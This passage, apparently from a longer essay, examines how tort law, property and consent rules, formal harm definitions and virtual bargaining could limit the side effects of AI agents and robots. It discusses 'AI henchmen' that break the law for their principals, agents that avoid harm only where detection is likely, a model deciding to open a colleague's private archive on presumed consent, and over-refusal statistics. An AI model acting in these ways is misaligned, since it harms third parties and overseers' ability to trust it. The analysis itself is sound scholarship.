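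Movable goods get less protection than land. The leading example for computers is the California Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Over 21 months, Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticizing the company's employment practices to as many as 35,000 employee addresses. He did not breach any security barriers, and he removed recipients from his list when they asked. When Intel demanded that he stop, he sent another mailing. Intel sued him for trespass to its computers, and the lower courts ordered him to stop.

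The Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to three, as Samson notes in *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*. The emails had not damaged Intel's computers, slowed them down or kept the company from using them. The majority attributed the time staff lost reading and discussing the messages to what the messages said, and compared them to an upsetting letter, which does not injure the mailbox.

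The majority relied on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under its rule, an owner can sue if someone takes a thing away, worsens its condition, reduces its quality or value, deprives the owner of its use for a substantial time, or harms some related legal interest. Owners cannot sue over harmless meddling, on the reasoning that their right to use reasonable force gives their belongings enough protection.

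If a robot slides a neighbour's vase an inch along the hall table, the neighbour therefore probably has no claim. If its user sends it into the neighbour's empty living room, the neighbour has a claim even if the robot touches nothing. Agents that work through software mostly affect goods rather than land, so the weaker rule for goods covers much of what they do. Courts had still let internet companies sue senders of bulk spam under that rule, because the volume of mail filled their storage and used up processing power. An agent that sends millions of unwanted messages is in the same position as those spammers, while one that sends only a few is in Hamidi's. Even a single message can support a different claim, such as defamation, because of its content.

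### Negligence, nuisance and consent

Most accidents are not trespasses, because nobody intended the contact. If the robot clips the vase on its way past, the neighbour would normally claim negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care that causes damage. The best-known attempt to make "reasonable care" exact comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution for which

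$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ is the loss if the accident happens. Hand concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

Suppose the robot can avoid a 1 percent risk of breaking the neighbour's vase by taking a detour, which adds half a minute and costs the user 20 cents. If the vase is worth \$60, the expected loss from going straight past is $0.01 \times 60$, or 60 cents. The detour costs less than that, so a careful person would take it. If the vase is worth \$10, the expected loss is only 10 cents, so going straight past is reasonable, and the neighbour bears the loss if the vase breaks.

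The robot used the same arithmetic to decide when to ask about a wallet that might have an owner. Like an impact measure, the Hand formula assigns a number to an effect, but that number is the owner's loss, and designers don't have to choose a weight such as $\lambda$. The formula therefore distinguishes an heirloom from a jam jar, while relative reachability with equally weighted states treats them alike.

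The neighbour may object that the formula weighs the user's convenience against the neighbour's property without asking them. Courts do not apply it mechanically. They usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, and few juries do the calculation. For unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts impose strict liability, so whoever is responsible must pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. The formula also covers only accidents. If the user orders the robot to smash the neighbour's vase, the user has committed an intentional tort and cannot defend it by showing that they gained more than the neighbour lost.

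Some side effects, such as noise, smoke and smells, can reach a neighbour without any obvious intruder crossing the boundary. They fall under nuisance, the tort of unreasonably interfering with someone's use of their land. Judges decide what is unreasonable based on how serious the interference is and what is normal in the area. In the English case *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), a London confectioner had pounded ingredients with heavy mortars for more than twenty years before the doctor next door built a consulting room beside his kitchen. The court ordered the confectioner to stop, but remarked that a nuisance in elegant Belgrave Square would not necessarily be one in industrial Bermondsey. Timing can matter too, so a robot lawnmower that is tolerable at noon may be a nuisance at three in the morning. Because judges use what is normal as their standard, they don't have to ask whether each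 neighbour has agreed to each sound.

Consent defeats most of these claims, but only for what the person agreed to. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court treated this as battery, the tort of touching someone without permission, even though the surgeon operated skilfully. In negligence, people can accept a risk without agreeing to the injury itself. For example, a spectator who sits close to the field at a baseball game usually can't sue if a stray ball hits them.

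### Necessity, and paying instead of asking

Sometimes there is no time to get permission. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a storm caught a family sailing on Lake Champlain, and they tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's employee untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that the family could sue. The owner could have refused them in calm weather, but necessity entitled them to use the dock during the storm, so the employee had no right to untie the boat.

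In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and caused \$500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but held that the shipping company had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock.

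In Hohfeld's terms, the storm suspended the dock owners' claim that others keep off, but in *Vincent* the owner still had a claim to compensation. The same rule would suit a robot that finds a fire in the hallway when the only water within reach is in the neighbour's vase. The robot may use the water, but if the vase breaks, the user owes the neighbour a replacement. A strict rule of consent would forbid using the water, while an impact measure might allow it but would give the neighbour no claim to compensation.

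Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced the standard terms for this difference in a 1972 article. *Beyond Data Ownership*, a law review article about privacy, summarizes their scheme. A property rule requires consent, so the two sides bargain over the price, while under a liability rule consent isn't required and a court sets the price. Calabresi and Melamed added a rule of inalienability, under which even a willing holder can't sell certain things, such as a human organ.

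Property and liability rules concern how an entitlement changes hands, so they are separate from who owns what. *Beyond Data Ownership* gives the example of a government that compulsorily buys land. The owner owns the land, but only a liability rule protects it against the government. Conversely, a tenant who sublets a room does so under a property rule, without owning the room.

The usual reason for a liability rule is that bargaining would be impractical or impossible. The ship's crew at Duluth could not negotiate in a storm, whereas the Jacques were at home and had already said no. *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970) shows how a court can move from one rule to the other. Dust and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were a nuisance to its neighbours, and New York courts would normally have ordered the plant to stop. But the plant had cost more than \$45 million, while the neighbours'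 losses totalled \$185,000. New York's highest court let the plant keep operating if it paid them.

A designer could build either rule into a robot. A property rule becomes a side constraint, as in Nozick's theory. Under a liability rule, the robot would choose the action that maximizes

$$V(a) - L(a)$$

where $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the user and $L(a)$ is the expected loss to everyone else. But subtracting $L$ inside the robot is only half of a liability rule. Somebody must also pay the neighbour, or the robot merely weighs the neighbour's loss before imposing it.

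*Beyond Data Ownership* also gives a reason not to rely on consent alone. Once a company has bought permission to use someone's data, any later misuse hurts that person but costs the company little, so the company has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. The article therefore recommends combining consent with liability for harm and lasting limits on use. The same reasoning applies when a neighbour lets the robot carry a vase upstairs. Permission makes it acceptable for the robot to handle the vase, and the threat of liability gives the people responsible for the robot a reason to make sure it doesn't drop the vase.

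### Defining harm precisely

Courts can recognize harm case by case, but a robot that is supposed to avoid harm needs a definition it can compute. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy: an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. When the possible outcomes form a finite list, their definition is

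$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $x$ is the situation and $y$ is the outcome. $\bar a$ is the default action used for comparison, and $y^*$ is an outcome it might have led to. $U$ measures how good each outcome is for the affected person, and $P$ is the probability of $y^*$ given everything that actually happened. Relative reachability has the same form, but it counts the states the agent can no longer reach, while this formula measures how much worse off a person is.

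Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under treatment 1, half of the 40 percent it fails to cure recover anyway, so both treatments save 80 percent. If treatment 2 kills at random, half of the people it kills would have recovered by themselves. Per 100 patients, the results are:

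| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that only maximizes survival has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract $\lambda h$ from the agent's usual objective, where $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent chooses treatment 1, as most doctors would.

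They also prove that, under mild conditions, any agent whose objective depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, will choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment, even if it can retrain. In a model of dosing for the drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

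This precision requires the agent to have a causal model. The two treatments have identical survival statistics, so the agent could not tell from survivor counts alone which treatment kills people who would have lived.

Simple comparisons with a default also go wrong when something else was about to cause the same loss. Suppose the robot breaks the neighbour's vase one second before a falling shelf would have crushed it. The vase would have broken anyway, so the formula counts no harm, just as the stepwise baseline did not count coffee spilled in a car that was about to crash. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by counting only the action's direct effect and ignoring that it also prevented the shelf from breaking the vase.

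Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a fuller definition of causation instead. To test whether an action caused an outcome, they allow some other facts to stay as they actually were. The shelf did not in fact break the vase. Holding that fixed, the vase would have survived without the robot, so the robot caused the breakage. An action then harms a person if it leads to an outcome $o$ for which

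$$u(o) < d \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < u(o')$$

where $u$ is the value of an outcome to that person, $d$ is a default level of well-being, and $o'$ is a better outcome that the person missed because the agent took this action rather than another. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), builds on the same notion of causation to measure how much harm there was.

Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead. The car would hit the vehicle in 8 seconds, but the car's driver, Bob, is entitled to 10 seconds' warning before he has to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Being unhurt is worth 1 to Bob, hitting the fence 0.5, and hitting the vehicle 0. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, hitting the fence is worse for him than the default. Holding fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt if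 the car had not steered into the fence. The car therefore harmed him.

In reality, carrying straight on would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues reserve "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would have turned out at least as well, so this one does not qualify. The manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob justifiably, which is close to the position of the ship's crew in *Vincent*. Bob may reply that the car could have alerted him at once and that he would have swerved to safety. If he is right, and alerting him is on the list of alternatives, the harm was strict. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about what the car could have done, but it does not settle that disagreement.

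### Where the default comes from

Both definitions need a default for comparison, just as impact measures need a baseline. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has hardly harmed him. The definition gives this answer if the default is that Robin has no clubs. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season for years, the default plausibly changes, and the verdict changes with it. Likewise, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

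Richens and colleagues add the case of a shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for. This is a harm because the customer was entitled to them. The default here depends only on who owns what. The same is true of the two vases, since by default the user's unwanted vase is thrown out and the neighbour's stays. A designer who measures harm to avoid questions of ownership will often have to answer them when choosing the default.

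The two groups also disagree about what kind of default to use. Richens and colleagues use a default action, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that, by this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines cannot harm anyone, even a patient who has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to the recommended drug. They use a default level of well-being instead, so the doctor has harmed the patient, though blamelessly. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and takes too much computation for all but simple models. Their formula suits a robot choosing between drug doses, while the definition by Beckers and colleagues seems better for deciding, after an accident, whether somebody has a complaint.

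Beckers and colleagues regard the flexible default as an advantage because it exposes what people are arguing about. A court can hear both sides before choosing a default, but a robot's designers have to choose one before the robot starts work, probably without hearing from the neighbour. Neither definition automatically covers the Jacques, who lost only control over their field. A designer who wanted to count that loss would have to include it in $U$ or $u$.

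### Giving tort duties to AI agents

Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is no longer necessary because language models can read statutes and court decisions directly. They propose that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves, and that designers should build agents that refuse to break the law, even on their principals' orders. They are unsure how many laws the agents should follow, but they put basic tort law among the most important, along with central parts of criminal and constitutional law.

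This would solve a problem with impact penalties and with the planner designed by Zhang and colleagues, both of which let the user order the robot to smash the neighbour's vase. Human agents have a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and O'Keefe and colleagues want the same limit for software. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever it seems worth the risk.

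On this proposal, an agent can have duties without being a legal person or having any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a knife that could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. They deny that the agent's duties excuse the people behind it, who should have to ensure that it follows the law. One way of holding those people liable depends on the agent's having duties. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs only if the employee has committed a tort, so applying that rule to AI requires a way to treat the agent's own conduct as tortious.

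Many torts also depend on what someone knew or intended, and critics say that software has no intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer intent from an agent's instructions, written reasoning and behaviour, much as they do with people and companies. Lawmakers could also drop the requirement of knowledge or intent. To stop agents from making false statements to get other people's money, for example, it may be enough to forbid the statements. Similarly, a bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model did something that would be negligence or an intentional tort in an adult human of sound mind.

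Other legal scholars draw on agency law. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to identify where delegation to AI goes wrong. An agent may know things its user doesn't, exceed its authority, act against the user's interests or pass work to other agents. For example, someone who tells an agent to turn \$100,000 into \$1 million on a retail website has not said which methods are off limits. Loyalty to the user does not protect third parties, so Kolt argues that agents should also serve a wider range of interests in society. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes that engineers treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid, without applying it directly to software.

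The research is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records the ideas of more than forty scholars who discussed the open questions in August 2025, and is not meant to state a consensus.

### Can damages deter a machine?

Tort law is supposed to compensate for harm and prevent it by making people pay. But financial penalties do not work on software, and Kolt sees no clear way to impose social disapproval on it either. On this view, a rule that restrains companies like Steenberg Homes would have no effect on a robot.

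The usual reply is that people would pay for the harm an agent causes. Kolt proposes dividing liability among those who design, operate and use the agent, who do respond to costs. If the robot's manufacturer expects to pay 60 cents every time the robot takes the risky path past the vase, and the detour costs 20 cents, the manufacturer has a reason to program the detour, even if the robot itself doesn't respond to costs.

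The reply is sound, but it depends on the victim finding a defendant who can pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had authorization to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Responsibility is even harder to establish when one agent creates or instructs another. Some harms would also bankrupt whoever caused them, and legal immunity often protects governments and their officials from having to pay.

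Liability may also give agents too little reason to avoid harms that are hard to detect. O'Keefe and colleagues note that if principals had to pay for their agents' torts, an AI henchman would have a reason to avoid torts, "especially those that are easily detectable and attributable." If a manufacturer trains its robots only to keep legal costs down, they may still break vases when no one is looking. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore support liability but do not want to rely on it. Where the stakes are high, above all in government, they would require anyone deploying an agent to show beforehand that it follows the law.

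Designers can also use tort law as a standard of conduct even where nobody could enforce it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that an agent's actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status. A designer can train a robot to avoid anything that would be a tort if a person did it, and test whether it does, without first settling who would be liable.

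## Cases in which the standards give different verdicts

A robot that avoided everything a court would call a tort would smash the user's unwanted vase on request but leave the neighbour's vase alone. A robot that followed a consent rule would do the same, so the vase cases don't help a designer choose between those two standards. The table adds three harder cases. Its impact column assumes relative reachability or AUP in the usual form, and its consent column assumes a strict rule against affecting anyone's person or property without permission.

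| What the agent does | Impact measure | Ownership and consent | Tort law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the user's unwanted vase with permission | Penalty | Permitted | No claim |
| Breaks the neighbour's vase | Same penalty | Forbidden | Claim, if deliberate or careless |
| Crosses a neighbour's field without leaving a trace | Little or no penalty | Forbidden | Claim, even without damage |
| Ruins a rival by fair competition | Large penalty, if the model includes the rival | Permitted | No claim |
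| Breaks a window to save a life | Penalty for the window | Forbidden unless the owner agrees | Permitted, but the user may have to pay |

The consent and tort standards give different verdicts only on the window. The impact standard differs from both on the unwanted vase, the field and the rival.

The two vases carry the same penalty, as calculated earlier. Undiscounted relative reachability also gives a penalty of zero for crossing the field, because the robot can still reach every state it could reach before. But the owner has not agreed to the crossing, and trespass to land does not require damage, as the court found in Steenberg Homes.

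Suppose the user owns a bakery, and the agent finds cheaper flour and cuts the price of bread until a rival bakery across the street closes. If the designers' model includes the rival bakery, a reachability penalty would apply to its closure, which makes many states harder to reach. AUP may also penalize the agent's success, since it counts gains in the agent's ability. Under the ownership standard, the agent needed no permission to win the customers, because the rival baker did not own them. Only a broader consent rule, like Singh's, would require the baker's consent.

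In the last case, a robot could break a window to rescue an unconscious visitor from a smoke-filled room while the owner of the house is away. Relative reachability penalizes the broken window and gives no credit for the rescue, because it ignores gains. The strict consent rule forbids breaking the window, but tort law allows it as a necessity. None of the three standards requires the robot to help, and in common-law countries people normally have no duty to rescue a stranger.

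### Large changes with permission, and wrongs without damage

The size of a change is an unreliable guide to whether a robot may make it. Permissible changes can be much larger than breaking an unwanted vase. If a user tells a robot to demolish a garage that the user owns outright, the robot makes a bigger and more permanent change than almost any other household task would, and normally nobody is wronged. But a robot that crosses a field without permission wrongs the field's owner, even if no trace is left the next day.

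Supporters of impact measures can reply that the designers should choose better auxiliary goals. Suppose the designers give an AUP agent a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the neighbour's vase is whole. If the agent breaks that vase, the auxiliary reward it could still collect falls to zero, so the penalty after scaling is 1, whereas the penalty for breaking the user's vase is 0. Uninvited crossings of the field are harder to penalise because the field looks the same afterwards. The designers would have to add a record of past crossings to the description of the world and stop the auxiliary reward whenever somebody crossed uninvited.

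With enough goals like these, the impact column would resemble the consent column. But the designers would first have to find out who owned what and whom the owners had invited, and a large enough task reward could still outweigh the impact of walking across the field.

### Loss without legal wrong

Lawyers call a loss like the baker's *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal wrong. According to Gordon's *Note on Singer's The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence* (1984), evidence of such losses began to accumulate in economic life and led jurists such as Holmes and Salmond to recognize that the law sometimes allows people to harm others. In Hohfeld's terms, the user has a liberty to attract the baker's customers, and the baker has no claim to keep them.

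The law may allow harm to a competitor even when it is intended. In *Mogul Steamship* (1892), an association of shipowners undercut a rival in the China tea trade in order to drive it out, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, denied the rival any remedy. *The Evolving Tort of Conspiracy to Restrain Trade Under Canadian Common Law* (Ross, 1996) explains that the Lords held that a victim of a trade restraint cannot sue for conspiracy to injure unless there was malice, and that Canadian courts have never rejected the decision. California has a similar rule for competition in general, which the law firm Stimmel Law summarizes as allowing a business to ruin a rival as long as it avoids wrongful conduct such as fraud, coercion or intimidation. If the user's agent had won its customers with fake reviews of the other bakery, the baker might well have a claim.

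This tolerance is reasonable, because if competitors needed each other's consent, any baker could stop a rival from selling cheaper bread. Still, a strict consent rule fully protects a $10 vase while leaving a family's livelihood unprotected, so it is hard to accept as an account of everything that matters about side effects.

Defenders of consent can reply that ownership was never meant to cover all of ethics, and they can add other duties. A duty of honesty would rule out the invented reviews, and a duty to rescue would support breaking the window to save the visitor. But duties to help can conflict with duties not to interfere, and side constraints were attractive partly because they rarely conflict. The designers would now need a rule for deciding whether the visitor's claim to rescue or the owner's claim to an intact window takes priority.

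Tort lawyers can point out that the necessity defense already settles this conflict. That seems to be the best of the three answers in the window case. But it doesn't help the baker, and it doesn't apply when breaking a rule would merely make everyone richer.

### What the neighbour would have agreed to

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, studied how people judge cases of that kind. In the study, a wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. The researchers suspected that people decide whether Hank may accept by imagining what he and the neighbour would agree to if they could talk, a process called virtual bargaining.

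In the first study, 360 online participants each judged ten acts, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each participant saw one offer, which was \$100, \$1,000, \$10,000, \$100,000, \$1 million or a threat to kill Hank's son. Another 100 people estimated the least that an owner would take to allow each act. Leaving out the threat, the researchers fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant} + 0.136\,\log(\text{offer}) - 0.212\,\log(\text{compensation})$$

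where $p$ is the share of participants who found the act acceptable. For compensation, they used a cautious figure, the amount that 90 percent of the estimates did not exceed. Both effects were statistically significant. Participants were more willing to accept an act when the stranger offered more, and less willing when the owner would want more.

The size of the offer made no difference to many participants, as a strict rule about property would require. About 60 percent rejected every act they judged, and the share accepting an act for money rarely passed half. The threat changed most people's minds. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports figures from the same set of judgments. In these, 87 percent thought Hank could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son, while 3 percent thought he could break all the neighbour's windows for \$100.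 People seem to accept something like the doctrine of necessity.

A simple comparison of gains and losses could also explain the pattern for money, so the second study tested where participants thought the money should go. Hank picks Steve's name from the phone book and can earn \$1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house some painters had painted by mistake. If only total welfare mattered, Hank should give the money to charity. If he simply cared about people whose houses had changed colour, he should treat Steve and Carol alike. Of the 163 participants who passed the comprehension checks, 42.3 percent said he should accept the offer and pay only Steve, while 41.7 percent said he should refuse. About 10 percent said he should pay both, 1.8 percent chose charity, and nobody chose to pay Carol alone.

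In the first study, many participants wanted Hank to give the neighbour half the money, even where the damage would cost far less to repair. Others chose roughly the cost of the damage, or the whole sum when the offer was too small to cover it. A court applying a liability rule would usually award only the loss. An even split is closer to the price the neighbour might have obtained under a property rule, under which Hank could not have earned anything without permission.

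The last study tested whether people imagine bargaining with a typical owner or with the particular owner in the case. Some participants read that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree, others that the neighbour was fiercely protective of the house and would probably refuse even a profitable deal. A first attempt with 145 usable responses was inconclusive, but in a repeat with 582, participants chose "accept and share" significantly more often for the reasonable neighbour. Harvey and Lois Jacque, who told the company that it was not a question of money, were presumably more like the protective neighbour.

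In follow-up work, *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues examined when people bother to imagine a bargain. In their scenario, the stranger offers Hank either \$50,000 or \$5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors, and 50 participants judged each offer. With the larger sum, participants rated painting the doors more acceptable (5.3 rather than 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7) and turning the stranger away less acceptable (5.9 rather than 6.4). Higher stakes seem to make people look beyond the rule. Even for \$5 million, though, participants found refusing at least as acceptable as painting.

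### Language models and imagined bargains

Language models did poorly in the first tests on these cases. Jin and colleagues used 54 of the property cases, and most people accepted breaking the rule in only 11 of them. A program that always answered "no" therefore scored 70.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken exceptions. Jin and colleagues then used a prompt that asked InstructGPT to consider the purpose of the rule and the gains and losses from breaking it. The prompt raised the model's score across three kinds of rule from 53.9 to 64.5. On the property cases, InstructGPT with this prompt scored 70.7, about the same as the program that always answered "no". InstructGPT was also poor at estimating how much compensation owners would want for damage to their property, and an imagined bargain depends on that estimate.

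Wu and colleagues asked three later models their question about the doors, 50 times each. GPT-4 rated painting slightly more acceptable for the larger sum (3.8) than for the smaller one (3.3), but gave refusal the maximum rating of 7 for both. Mixtral's rating for painting rose from 3.5 to 5.1, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant change.

More recent work asks whether a model can use the method on request. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should aim for what the affected parties would agree to, and treat rules as cheap approximations of such agreements. One way to define the ideal agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, the arrangement $x$ that maximizes

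$$\prod_i \Delta u_i(x)$$

where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is what party $i$ gains compared with no deal. Suppose that Hank's neighbour would want at least \$1,000 for a painted mailbox, that the stranger offers \$1 million, and that both men care only about the money. If Hank pays the neighbour $s$ dollars, the product is $(1{,}000{,}000 - s)(s - 1{,}000)$, which is largest when $s$ is \$500,500. This is very close to the even split that many participants chose. If the stranger offers only \$100, no payment out of it would satisfy the neighbour, so there is no deal.

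Simulating a bargain takes time and computing power, so the proposal is to follow a rule in ordinary cases and simulate only when a case is unusual and the stakes are high enough. The researchers tested four models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini, on 240 cases about AI agents. They marked following the rule as correct in half the cases and breaking it as correct in the other half, where breaking it would do slight harm and benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. Models allowed to choose a method were also highly accurate, with shorter answers.

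In one of the cases marked "yes", an AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is away and unreachable. Without the email, the team may lose a \$1.2 million bonus pool and Chloe may lose her job security. DeepSeek R1 answered "no" both when asked for a simple verdict and when told to apply rules. After imagining a negotiation, it answered "yes", reasoning that Chloe would probably consent.

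The high scores show that models can carry out this procedure, but they are weak evidence that it is right. The researchers set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to treat the imagined result as the moral answer. The researchers did not ask real people in Chloe's position what they would decide. An assistant that followed the procedure would be treating its prediction of Chloe's decision as her consent, which OpenAI's Model Spec forbids even when the person is the model's own user.

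Without such instructions, models seem to reason differently. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 621 cases in which a model kept to a stable line of moral reasoning. The model never relied solely on contractarianism, the theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested parties, though the three models tested could do so when told to. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) collected 14,650 responses to requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise indefensible. Models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), by contrast, extra details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most models towards breaking the rule. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will make exceptions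 where people would.

### From people's judgments to a rule for machines

The experiments are good evidence about what people will tolerate. Many people treat the owner's permission as a rule with exceptions, which depend more on the owner's interests and character than on the size of the physical change. This counts against a plain impact measure as a description of ordinary morality, and also against the strictest consent rule, at least where a life is at stake.

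It doesn't follow that a machine should make the same exceptions. The participants in the first study were American residents recruited online, and they judged a man facing a bizarre, one-time offer. They were also divided. In the phone-book study, almost equal numbers wanted Hank to pay Steve and wanted him to refuse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that models tend to give nearly uniform answers to dilemmas on which people's answers vary, so a model trained on the majority view could follow it every time, even when the majority is narrow.

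A model can also match people's verdicts for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the reasons people and models gave for their moral judgments. When judging excuses for not doing a duty, people most often called the excuse irrelevant, while models most often called it morally wrong. A robot that leaves the neighbour's vase alone only because smashing things sounds bad may still take the vase if its task is to move it quietly to the user's own shelf.

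An agent that copied human judgment perfectly would also copy its weaknesses. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that people may skew an imagined bargain in their own favour, and an agent rewarded for finishing its task has a similar incentive to conclude that everyone would have agreed. Bargains also favour whoever can more easily walk away. *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2024) argues that moral judgments reflect such differences, so a robot that copied them might offer a worse deal to a neighbour who badly needs money. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* objects that it is unclear why the outcome of a negotiation that never took place should give anyone a reason to act.

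The case for exceptions is strongest when someone would die because of the wait, and the law already provides an exception for that. When only profit is at stake, the ratings that Wu and colleagues collected suggest that few people would blame a robot for declining to act. They would have more reason to blame one that guessed wrong, and across many homes some wrong guesses are certain. Suppose robots in 1,000 homes each paint a neighbour's door whenever the payment reaches the cautious figure from the first study, which covers 90 percent of the estimates. If the estimates are accurate, about 100 of the owners would have wanted more. Unlike Hank, who knows his neighbour, the robots' manufacturer would know in advance that the rule would wrong about 100 people, but not which ones.

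## Tiny effects and risks that nobody agreed to

Most of a robot's effects on other people are far smaller than painting a door. While a household robot carries boxes, the neighbour hears its motor through the wall, its lamp lights their window for a second, and its charger draws on the power grid both homes share. Rarely, it also drops something. The neighbour has agreed to none of this. If designers forbid every effect on a person or their property without that person's consent, the robot would not be allowed even to switch on.

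People would fare no better under such a rule. *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) gives the example of a driver who backs out of a driveway and sends a few particles of exhaust into a neighbour's lungs. Under the rule, the driver couldn't take the car out if the neighbour refused permission, whatever the driver offered in return.

D'Alessandro points out that proposals to build AI around boundaries have much in common with libertarian ethics, and urges their supporters to read that literature rather than work out the same ideas again. Many libertarians hold that people own themselves much as they own their belongings, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what this implies for tiny infringements.

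### Paying for small crossings

In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) argued that natural property rights of the kind John Locke defended are so strict about pollution that they would restrict much of the freedom their supporters want to protect. He also argued that they may be too lax about risks that never end in damage. If a robot swings a ladder within an inch of a neighbour's vase and happens to miss, a rule that only forbids damaging the vase gives the neighbour no grounds for complaint.

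In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, Sobel (2012) imagines a pollutant from cars, planes and lawnmowers whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If the strength of a property right doesn't depend on how much an infringement hurts, making one person itch requires as much social good to justify as taking one person's spare kidney. Because the pollutant reaches a great many people, much of the world's industry and transport would have to stop.

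Nozick accepted that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, but he also thought that a society that forbade every risky act would not count as free. His main answer, as Sobel reads him, was to fall back on a liability rule, under which each victim's own standards determine how much compensation is enough. Polluters could pay into a fund that compensates everyone for the small risk.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick favours prohibiting acts that people fear even when they expect to be compensated. He imagines someone announcing that he may break your arm next month and will pay you \$2,000 if he does. You would spend the month afraid, even if you thought \$2,000 covered the injury. You would not be afraid if he might take your car instead and compensate you fully. A designer could follow Nozick by having the manufacturer pay for vases the robot chips while forbidding the robot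 any risky contact with people.

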